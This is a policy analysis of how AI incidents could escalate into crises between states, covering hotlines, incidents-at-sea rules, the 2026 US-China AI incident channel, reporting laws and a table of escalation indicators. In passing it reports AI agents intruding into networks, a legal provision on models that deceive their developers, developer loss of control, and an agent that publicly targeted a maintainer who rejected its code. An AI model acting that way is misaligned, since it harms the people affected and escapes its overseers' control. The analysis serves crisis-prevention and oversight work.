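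The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes something similar for war. A treaty would require every military AI system to include a circuit breaker, tied to a measure of escalation such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If fighting grew too fast, the systems would suspend or reduce attacks while surveillance continued.

The article acknowledges the main problem, that nobody can halt two hostile armed forces the way an exchange can halt all its traders at once. It also concedes that an aggressor might reach its goals while staying just below the level that triggers the circuit breaker. Checking compliance would be harder still, because inspectors can count missiles but can't easily tell what software they run, and a government could remove the circuit breaker in an update.

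Another difference is that the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices that afternoon, but no one can undo the sinking of a ship. Falling share prices also tend to limit themselves, because cheap shares attract buyers, whereas a weakened enemy may attract another attack. On the other hand, trading programs act in milliseconds, while ships and drones usually need minutes or hours to get into position. The comparison fits cyber operations best, because software can attack and reply about as fast as trading programs do.

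Governments can limit their own systems without a treaty. An air force could require a human decision before any strike across a border, or cap how many targets its software may attack in an hour. Either limit might cause it to lose some engagements, so it would be more willing to accept one if it could withstand those losses.

### Which states would automate?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) centers on whether a state can safely wait before acting. Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that states are less likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces if they are confident in their second-strike capability, the ability to survive an attack and hit back.

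A government that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in a surprise attack has reason to value speed over reliability. It may plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, give lower commanders permission to fire, or let software make some of the decisions. A government with submarines that an enemy can't find gains much less from speed, because it can wait to see whether the warning is real. It would still bear the full risk of a software error, so the risk of automating outweighs the benefit. Schelling made much the same argument in 1960.

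Horowitz points out that senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of the nuclear system, and that the air force planned to keep a crew on its B-21 bomber. Russia, which is weaker than the United States in conventional forces, has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including a long-range torpedo called Poseidon. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be tempted. In the wargame with 580 players, some teams with vulnerable nuclear command systems handed launch authority to junior commanders or machines, which gives this some support.

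Russia does not fit the theory well, because it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals and many ways to retaliate. A government's fears may matter more than its actual forces. Horowitz also suggests that autocrats may like automation because they distrust their own soldiers, and better submarines would not remove that distrust. He says there is not yet enough evidence to settle the matter.

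Johnson warns that AI could also weaken the confidence this argument depends on, by making submarines and mobile missile launchers easier to track. Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon. A launcher can move before a missile reaches it, and tracking submarines would require huge numbers of sensors, as well as better batteries and underwater communications. He accepts that faster progress would increase the danger. AI already does original mathematical research, which the average expert in a 2017 survey he cites expected to take about 45 years, but faster progress in software does not remove the need for those sensors, batteries and communications.

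AI could also make false alarms less dangerous. A system that detected a real launch sooner would give leaders more time to think, and a government that distrusted a reliable system might ignore it when it correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz expects the greatest danger early on, when people trust AI more than its performance justifies. Even a well-tested system could have an accident that a rival mistook for an attack, so he also suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems.

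The argument is less reassuring about minor incidents than about nuclear war. Even a state with a perfectly secure nuclear force may automate its air defences, drones and cyber operations, because a slow reply can mean losing a ship or a network. Secure nuclear forces would give its leaders less reason to panic if one of those systems made a mistake, but they would not prevent the mistake or stop a rival from responding to it.

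## What has stopped incidents from growing

Governments have mostly tried to stop incidents from growing at the fourth of the seven steps, where one government decides what the other meant. They telephone each other, agree in advance how their ships and aircraft will behave near each other, and give notice of anything that might look like an attack. If that fails, an inquiry or a carefully worded apology can still allow both sides to end the confrontation. These arrangements are older than AI, and each kind has failed at least once.

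### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link the following June, and it opened on 30 August 1963. The link, nicknamed the "red telephone", was a set of teleprinters. Each side typed in its own language instead of speaking, because a leader talking through an interpreter might be misunderstood or say something rash.

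The first serious test of the hotline between Washington and Moscow came during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and killed 34 of its crew. Israel said it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one. American carrier aircraft took off to help, and the crews of Soviet warships in the same waters could have concluded that the United States was joining the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the planes were doing.

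India did not use its military hotline to warn Pakistan about the stray BrahMos missile in 2022. But on 10 May 2025 a Pakistani general called his Indian counterpart, and the two countries' ceasefire took effect less than an hour and a half later. American diplomats had already been pressing both governments to stop fighting, so the call settled the details of a decision they had largely made.

The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that on the few occasions when Americans had used a hotline to Beijing, it had "just rung in an empty room". Analysts usually explain this by saying that Chinese officers may lack authority to say anything until the party leadership has settled on a position, and that Beijing also uses silence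 to show displeasure. Giving duty officers permission in advance to pass on basic facts would let them answer without waiting for the leadership, but Beijing could still choose to stay silent.

### Rules for encounters at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American carrier. On 25 May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which gave officers on both sides practical rules:

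- Ships watching the other side's vessels keep far enough away to avoid a collision.
- Crews do not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges.
- Pilots approach with the greatest caution. They do not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects near them.
- Ships manoeuvring close to each other signal what they are about to do.
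- Each side gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- The navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their attachés, and hold a yearly review.

According to commonly quoted American figures, dangerous incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to June 1983. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain some of the fall, but the number was still low in 1983, when relations were very bad again, which suggests that the agreement itself had an effect. In 1985 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success" and gave much of the credit to its yearly meetings, where naval officers could settle complaints in private.

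The rules did not cover submerged submarines, and in March 1984 a Soviet submarine surfaced into the path of the American carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The rules also could not help when one side wanted a collision. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a right to sail through Soviet waters in the Black Sea.

That second weakness has mattered more with China. The United States and China adopted rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air a year later. Yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The Soviet navy also sailed near other countries' coasts and wanted to do so safely, whereas China mainly objects to the American surveillance flights themselves and so has less reason to make them safer.

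### Advance notice

Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have promised each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Such notice is easy to give and reveals little, but it works only if it reaches the people watching the radar.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but the message did not reach the radar crews, who saw what resembled a missile fired from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time in such an alert. The rocket soon proved to be heading away from Russia, and Russia's relations with the West were fairly good at the time. How close Yeltsin came to deciding to launch is disputed.

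A 1971 agreement requires the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. They must also report signs of interference with their missile warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. This rule would seem to cover an AI agent that got into such a system, although the negotiators can't have had one in mind.

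### The collision near Hainan

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 110 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, had been flying very close to the American aircraft and died in the crash. The badly damaged EP-3 landed at a military airfield on Hainan without permission, and China detained its crew of 24.

Each government blamed the other's pilot. China demanded an apology, and President George W. Bush demanded the crew's return. American diplomats struggled for hours to reach any Chinese official who could discuss the matter, even though the two militaries had signed a consultation agreement in 1998. That agreement provided for meetings but, unlike the 1972 US-Soviet agreement, set no rules for encounters.

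The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, ended the standoff on 11 April with a letter to China's foreign minister. He asked the minister to tell the Chinese people and Wang's family that "we are very sorry for their loss". He also wrote that the United States was very sorry that the plane had entered China's airspace and landed without verbal clearance. He did not say that the Americans had caused the collision or had been wrong to fly there. Chinese state media translated "very sorry" as *shenbiao qianyi*, an expression of deep regret that can also mean an apology. Beijing could tell its public that Washington had apologised, while Washington could describe the letter as only an expression of sympathy. China released the crew the next day.

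The letter also arranged a meeting on the causes of the EP-3 collision. Both sides attended, but each kept to its own account of what had happened. China later asked for about $1 million for its costs and refused an offer of $34,567. A Russian cargo plane carried the dismantled EP-3 home that July. The inquiry and the compensation both failed, but the crew was already free by then, so neither failure did much harm.

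The ambiguous wording worked partly because newspapers and television controlled the news in 2001. Today, anyone in China could use AI to translate Prueher's letter within seconds and see that it admitted no fault, although censors could limit how far the translation spread.

### The Chinese balloon

On 28 January 2023 a Chinese balloon carrying surveillance equipment entered American airspace over Alaska. It drifted across Canada and reached Idaho three days later. The American government said nothing in public until people in Montana had photographed it. On 3 February China expressed regret and said the balloon was a civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, postponed a visit to Beijing the same day. An American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina on 4 February.

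Immediately after the United States shot down the balloon, its defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation by shooting the balloon down. China had already suspended several regular military meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan.

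China's explanation may have been partly true. General Mark Milley, then America's most senior military officer, said that September that winds too strong for the balloon's motor had probably carried it there. The Pentagon also judged that the balloon had not collected intelligence while crossing the country. But few Americans were likely to believe China's account of the route when it was also calling the balloon a weather airship.

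The incident made further incidents more likely. American air defence staff adjusted their radars to show smaller and slower objects, and fighters shot down three more objects in three days. President Biden later said that these most likely belonged to companies, hobbyists or research institutions. Something similar could happen after an AI incident if engineers who missed an intrusion make their alarms more sensitive and then blame ordinary faults on foreign states.

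Blinken made his trip in June, and Biden and Xi restored the military talks in November. Nobody had died, and both governments wanted a summit. Those two facts probably did more to limit the damage than any arrangement did.

### Inquiries, apologies and compensation

An inquiry can help even if the accused state rejects its findings. On 26 March 2010 an explosion sank the *Cheonan*, a South Korean warship, and killed 46 sailors. Many South Koreans immediately suspected the North. The government waited almost two months for a report by investigators from South Korea, the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden, who blamed a North Korean torpedo. North Korea denied it and asked to send its own inspectors, but the South refused. By the time the findings came out, the South Korean government had decided to end most trade with the North and go to the UN Security Council. Unlike the inquiry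 after Dogger Bank, this one produced no agreement on the facts, but it gave the South Korean government a reason to wait.

Compensation can settle claims for damage even when states still disagree about whether the act was intentional. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Bill Clinton apologised repeatedly, but President Jiang Zemin did not take his call for almost a week. The United States eventually paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the three dead, and $28 million for the building. China paid $2.87 million for the damage that protesters had done to American diplomatic property. Many Chinese people still think the bombing was deliberate.

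A late apology can work too. In June 2016, seven months after Turkey shot down the Russian jet, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan wrote to Vladimir Putin. Moscow called the letter an apology, Ankara called it an expression of regret, and Russia began to lift its sanctions. Turkey had lost many Russian tourists by then and needed them back. As in 2001, both leaders already wanted to end the quarrel, and the wording allowed them to.

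### Proposals for military AI

In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on autonomous incidents modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would agree how their uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave when they meet other forces, and how to clear up what happened if one went wrong. Their other suggestions included marking autonomous systems so that others can recognise them, and keeping them out of some areas.

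In one respect, getting drones to follow rules should be easier than getting ships to follow them in 1972. A captain can ignore a rule to show off, but a navy can program it into every drone it owns. But the 1972 rules relied on seamanship. An officer knows roughly what "the greatest caution" means, while software needs something closer to a distance and a speed. The Soviet side wanted fixed distances, and the negotiators left them out. A rival might also use published distances to work out how to block a drone or make it turn away.

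The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has studied confidence-building measures for AI since 2022. Many of the measures under discussion are modest, such as exchanging national policies, agreeing on terms and comparing how armed forces test their systems. A government that knows how its neighbour tests drones has some basis for judging whether a claimed malfunction is plausible, though these measures would not stop a crisis already under way. Older measures often relied on things observers could count, such as tanks or troops, and there is much less to observe in software.

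The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, covers how each state manages its own military AI. Governments that endorse it promise to test systems thoroughly, train the people who use them to avoid automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but these promises aren't legally binding. By late 2024 almost 60 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. An early version also called for human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed in November 2023 dropped this.

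At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind, but it did not commit either of them to inspections or further talks. It also did not cover the conventional drones, cyber tools and intelligence reports that are more likely to cause a small incident.

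### Where American and Chinese talks stand

American and Chinese officials met once in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but no regular series of meetings followed. The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing two years later. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that China had given no time frame and that the United States had made no similar announcement.

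On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue held within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

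Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. On 26 September both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, with the next round due in November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the channel one sentence. The White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

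Someone involved in the talks on the Chinese side said time had been very short, so the two countries had left the specifics for November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary lists what the specifics would have to include: a shared definition of a major risk, the incidents each side must report and by when, the information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report.

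In November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover testing methods as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

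Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)), and Trump said they had agreed that guardrails were good (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). Bessent went further the next day, saying the two governments agree that a person must be involved before either launches a "major military operation" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the word "major" excludes most of the small encounters that could start a crisis. Udinmwen wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military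 AI* (2026)).

By early December, the two governments had agreed to have a channel for AI incidents, but neither appears to have announced that it was open or that the November round of the dialogue had taken place. They may have made more progress in private. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

| | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
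|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The two navies | Not announced; the first talks took place within trade consultations |
| What they report | Collisions, damage and other incidents at sea | Not defined |
| Rules of behaviour | Detailed | None announced |
| Regular review | Every year | No dates announced after November |

The link to trade could be a problem. Trade officials meet often and have working relationships, which may be why the idea got this far. But if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese naval network at night, the warning would have to reach the navy within hours, and a trade ministry is not an obvious route. The planned military memorandum might solve this if officials decide beforehand which of the two channels to use.

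The United States and Russia have had something similar for cyber incidents since 2013, when they added cyber warnings to the work of their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed around the clock. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this system to warn Moscow against interfering with the American election. The message got through, but the system was meant for clearing up misunderstandings and was unlikely to end the deliberate campaign the Americans were complaining about.

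### Objections to an AI incident channel

China's record suggests that it might ignore the line when it matters. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that China did not follow up a November 2023 meeting on nuclear arms control, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. Washington likewise broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine. Both governments have stopped talks over a rival's conduct, and they could stop using a channel for AI incidents for the same reason.

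However, an AI alert differs from the calls that China refused. Austin was calling a government whose balloon he had just helped to shoot down, whereas an alert would come from the state whose own system had gone wrong, so the recipient would have strong reason to read it. A written alert would be useful even without a reply. The greater danger is probably that the sender stays silent, as India did for two days in 2022, because it is embarrassed, does not yet know what happened, or would have to reveal a secret system. Requiring states to send a short first notice within hours and explain later would make silence harder to excuse.

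An agreement could also excuse recklessness. Chinese officials have reportedly compared crisis arrangements to a seat belt for a speeding driver, because they think such arrangements encourage the United States to operate closer to China. Pottinger and Turpin, by contrast, complain that Beijing exploits America's fear of accidents. A state might deploy less reliable drones if it expected its neighbour to accept an apology by phone.

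If an agreement halves the chance that any one incident grows into a crisis, the number of incidents would have to double to cancel the benefit. If it cuts the chance by only 10%, an increase of about 11% is enough. The fall in incidents after 1972 suggests that an agreement need not encourage recklessness, but the 1972 agreement also restrained behaviour. A bare hotline has no rules on behaviour, so the objection that it encourages recklessness is stronger against the AI channel as it stands. A yearly review would help, because a government would have to explain why it was still flying a drone after reporting the same malfunction three times.

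The objection that companies are not parties is the hardest to answer. In 1972 the two navies commanded the ships that caused the trouble, whereas private companies run most of the AI agents that strayed in 2026. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an intrusion it has not heard of, and OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia. Domestic law can close part of this gap. California's SB 53 generally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is far too long if a foreign ministry has already found the intruder, and no deadline helps if the company has missed the incident. Gilad Abiri (2026) argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an essay for the Chinese outlet Caixin, that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

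A hotline between governments can help contain an incident even when a private company is involved, as it did in Syria. In February 2018 several hundred pro-government fighters, among them Russians from the private military company Wagner, advanced on a base housing American soldiers. American officers called their Russian counterparts on a hotline set up to keep the two air forces apart, and the Russians said the attackers were not theirs. American aircraft and artillery then killed many of the attackers. Because Moscow had disowned Wagner's men, neither government had to treat the battle as a clash between Russia and the United States. A government could disown a company's AI agent in the same way and let the victim block it. That would be harder if the victim believed the company took orders from the state, as many people rightly believed of Wagner.

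## Signs that an incident is becoming a crisis

A hotline is of little use if the officer on duty doesn't realise that an incident is worth a call. Intelligence agencies faced a similar problem in the Cold War, so they listed things the other side would probably do before attacking, such as moving fuel forward or cancelling leave. Each item was an indicator, which is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that a situation is moving towards or away from crisis.

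### How to build an indicator

An analyst starts with a hypothesis that could be proved wrong, for example that a government will treat a stray drone as an attack. The analyst then asks what that government would do differently if the hypothesis were true, and picks signs that somebody can observe, such as closed airspace, a recalled ambassador or missile launchers leaving their garages. Each sign needs a threshold, set in advance so that nobody can shift it when the news is unwelcome, and someone who will collect the information. The list also needs signs of calming, such as an invitation to inspect the wreckage, because officials can't tell from warning signs alone when the danger is easing.

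The Soviet Union's Operation RYAN was a poor warning system. From 1981 the KGB told its officers abroad to look for preparations for a Western nuclear attack. It told those in London to count the lit windows in government buildings at night and to watch the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are not paid. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them.

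Windows lit late at night are a poor indicator because they are about as common in peacetime as before an attack. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1%, and windows are lit late on 90% of nights before an attack and 80% of other nights. Seeing lit windows then raises the chance of an attack only to 1.1%. If armed forces cancel leave before 60% of attacks but only 5% of the time otherwise, seeing them cancel leave raises the chance to about 11%.

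A sign that is always present can't show that an incident is becoming a crisis. Gomez and colleagues borrow a solution from banks, which expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. They argue that an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm should trigger a report. Someone monitoring drone incursions in the Baltic states could likewise react to an unusual month instead of to every drone. But identifying abnormal changes requires a baseline drawn from many past events, and Gomez and colleagues concede that there are still too few recorded AI incidents for reliable baselines.

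### Databases and reporting rules

Public databases of AI incidents are useful for counting and comparing incidents afterwards, but they often depend on the press. For instance, the AI Incident Database entry on the breach at Hugging Face lists articles from The Guardian, Reuters and Wired. A database that relies on press reports can't provide early warning of an incident that journalists haven't found yet.

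Reporting laws should bring information to governments sooner. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But Jonathan Snow, an official at that office, told a hearing in August 2026 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why reporting the attack may not have been mandatory. Since the attack injured nobody and did limited damage, only the law's provision on models that deceive their developers could apply. That provision also requires that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition of an incident. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody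 can tell whether an incident meets these conditions without the facts a report is supposed to supply.

Even a report that the law requires may contain little information. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not require the company to report which country the victim is in or when the company learned of the incident. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary without names, but this will be too late and too general to warn of a crisis.

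Article 73 of the EU AI Act normally gives the provider of a high-risk AI system 15 days to report a serious incident, the same as California's deadline. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the EU has postponed its main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027. These include the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so Article 73 probably applies to few systems until then.

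Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The office has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

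AI companies have reported incidents unevenly so far. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) think the law required this but may not cover future incidents (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, and the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). In November the European Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This suggests that the Commission probably was not monitoring incidents for signs of a crisis.

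Both laws also leave out most military activity. The EU's act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government.

### Conflict forecasts

Conflict forecasters estimate how likely fighting is, regardless of what triggers it. In 2010, Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a model for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government. The model used only a few facts about each country, including its type of government and infant mortality rate. Two years ahead, it was more than 80% accurate in distinguishing countries that went on to suffer civil war or another kind of collapse from those that stayed stable.

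Thomas Chadefaux's 2014 study is more relevant because it includes wars between states. Chadefaux counted reports of tension in a century of newspapers and found that they rose sharply before wars. The method could predict the outbreak of a war within the next few months with up to 85% confidence, using only what was known at the time. For wars between states, the signal often appeared more than a year ahead. Fabricated news stories could inflate the count in a similar system today.

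ViEWS, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. Most of these conflicts are civil wars. In a competition to forecast changes in violence in Africa, a combination of the entries did better than the average single model.

A model with 80% accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms when the event is rare. If 2% of countries collapse in a given period, and the model correctly classifies 80% of those and 80% of the rest, only about 7.5% of the countries it flags will collapse. These systems also forecast over months or years, so a minister cannot use them to predict how tonight's incident will end. Gartzke argues that leaders usually settle the disputes they can see will end in war, which suggests that better data won't entirely fix these problems.

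A monitor could still use forecasts to decide where to be strict, setting lower thresholds for pairs of states whose forecast risk is high. It could also track the five intermediate variables that Kempkey and colleagues identified, such as how much time leaders have to decide.

### The framework of Gomez and colleagues

The most developed test for sorting AI incidents by whether they need an international response comes from Gomez and colleagues, who took parts of it from public health, finance and other fields. It runs through eight criteria:

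1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude this type of incident?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or did the developer lose control? Any of these calls for escalation even if nobody has been harmed yet.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with recent ones? If so, assess them together.
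5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, and is the harm severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems or countries share?

The answers lead to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" here means that countries need to coordinate, not that a conflict is getting worse. "Alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. The researchers tried the framework on ten incidents:

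| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | The espionage campaign that Anthropic blamed on China; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; Russian-linked websites that fed disinformation into AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code |
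| Discard | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military AI targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later attacked a school |

The military case concerned Lavender and The Gospel, systems that Israel's armed forces reportedly used to identify targets. The case failed the second criterion because the framework applies the exclusions in existing regulation, though it proposes none of its own. Nobody assessed how much harm the systems had done or whether other countries were affected.

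The same rule would probably have discarded the report about the Chinese ship. It would have excluded India's stray BrahMos missile even sooner, because AI did not cause the accident. The Medicare breach could have qualified for immediate escalation as a loss of developer control, though it never threatened relations between Australia and the United States. These results suit the framework's purpose, which is to find incidents that regulators need to handle together, but they make it a poor guide to which incidents might lead to fighting.

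Gomez and colleagues also considered intent as a criterion but rejected it, because officials can rarely determine it when they first sort incidents. International health rules similarly require countries to report certain outbreaks, whether natural or deliberate. Leaving intent out is sensible for a first warning, since waiting for proof of intent would delay the warning too long. A crisis monitor would have to add intent back at the next stage, because governments then decide whether they are under attack.

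Another framework, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), matches responses to different kinds of loss of control over AI but, according to its conclusion, leaves out detection, verification and international coordination.

### Indicators for each step

No published list of warning signs appears to cover the whole path from an incident to a crisis between states. The indicators below are therefore a new synthesis, except for two adapted from the sources named beside them. The thresholds are all starting guesses that anyone using them to monitor incidents would need to adjust.

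| Step | Sign of worsening | Sign of calming | Who would see it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Event | Three incidents with the same cause in 90 days (adapted from Gomez and colleagues) | The operator withdraws or repairs the system | The company or armed force that runs the system |
| 2. Notice | More than three days between the operator's discovery and its warning to the victim (adapted from Arnold and Llerena) | A warning within 24 hours | The operator |
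| 3. Blame | An intelligence report contains AI-made conclusions without a label, or officials accuse a state on one kind of evidence | Two independent kinds of evidence agree, or officials say they don't yet know | Intelligence agencies |
| 4. Intent | No official denial or explanation within 12 hours of the victim noticing, or a hotline call unanswered for an hour | An explanation with logs, or an offer of inspection | Foreign and defence ministries |
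| 5. Pressure | A leader threatens retaliation in public, or a false claim passes a million views uncorrected | Leaders say they will wait for an inquiry | The public and social media companies |
| 6. Response | An unscheduled rise in force readiness, or expelled diplomats | Forces return to routine | Armed forces and satellite companies |
| 7. Answer | The other side raises its readiness or retaliates | An apology, compensation or a joint inquiry | Both governments |

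A single sign should only make an analyst look more closely. A simple rule would be to raise the alarm only when there are signs of worsening at three different steps. Counting steps is safer than counting signs because two signs at the same step may have the same origin. For example, one angry speech can produce both a threat and a viral falsehood.

### The table applied to four cases

The test below assumes that the monitor could see everything, which no real monitor could.

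| Case | Signs the table would have caught | What it would have missed | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach, 2026 | Similar intrusions by other agents; 30 days between discovery and warning | Nothing important | No |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Unlabelled AI content; forces preparing to board | China's silence, because nobody had asked it anything | No |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | Early blame; threats; expelled diplomats; Pakistani retaliation | Most of the fakes, which spread after the fighting began | Yes, about two weeks before the strikes |
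| BrahMos missile, 2022 | Two days without an explanation; Pakistan's reported preparations to fire | India's failure to use the hotline | No |

The rule worked for the Medicare breach. The delay was bad, but OpenAI's admission was a strong sign of calming and no crisis followed.

The rule failed where it mattered most, in the case of the Chinese ship. The Americans went almost straight from a false belief about the cargo to a military response, without a public quarrel or a question to Beijing, so there were too few steps at which a sign could appear. Under a better rule, an unlabelled AI conclusion would be enough to stop an operation if the case for using force depended on it. The third criterion of Gomez and colleagues is similar in that some events trigger it before any harm has occurred.

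The alarm would have been correct for May 2025, but the signs specific to AI would have added almost nothing, because anyone reading a newspaper already knew that a clash was possible. Within two days of the killings at Pahalgam, India had suspended a treaty on sharing river water and expelled Pakistani military attachés, and Pakistan had closed its airspace to Indian airlines.

The BrahMos case shows that one indicator in the table is badly worded. It counts unanswered hotline calls, but India never called. The indicator should be silence on the hotline after an incident that either side knows about. It is debatable whether the rule should have triggered an alarm in this case. Two of the seven steps showed signs of worsening and nobody was hurt, but Pakistan had reportedly prepared a missile.

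Four cases are far too few to validate the table, and the test is too easy because the thresholds were chosen with these cases in mind. A fair test would keep the current thresholds unchanged and apply them to future incidents.

### How many false alarms?

Suppose that one incident in a thousand turns serious, and that a monitor catches 90% of the serious ones and raises a false alarm over 5% of the rest. Few real systems would do as well. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 incidents, of which ten are serious.

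| False-alarm rate | Serious incidents caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
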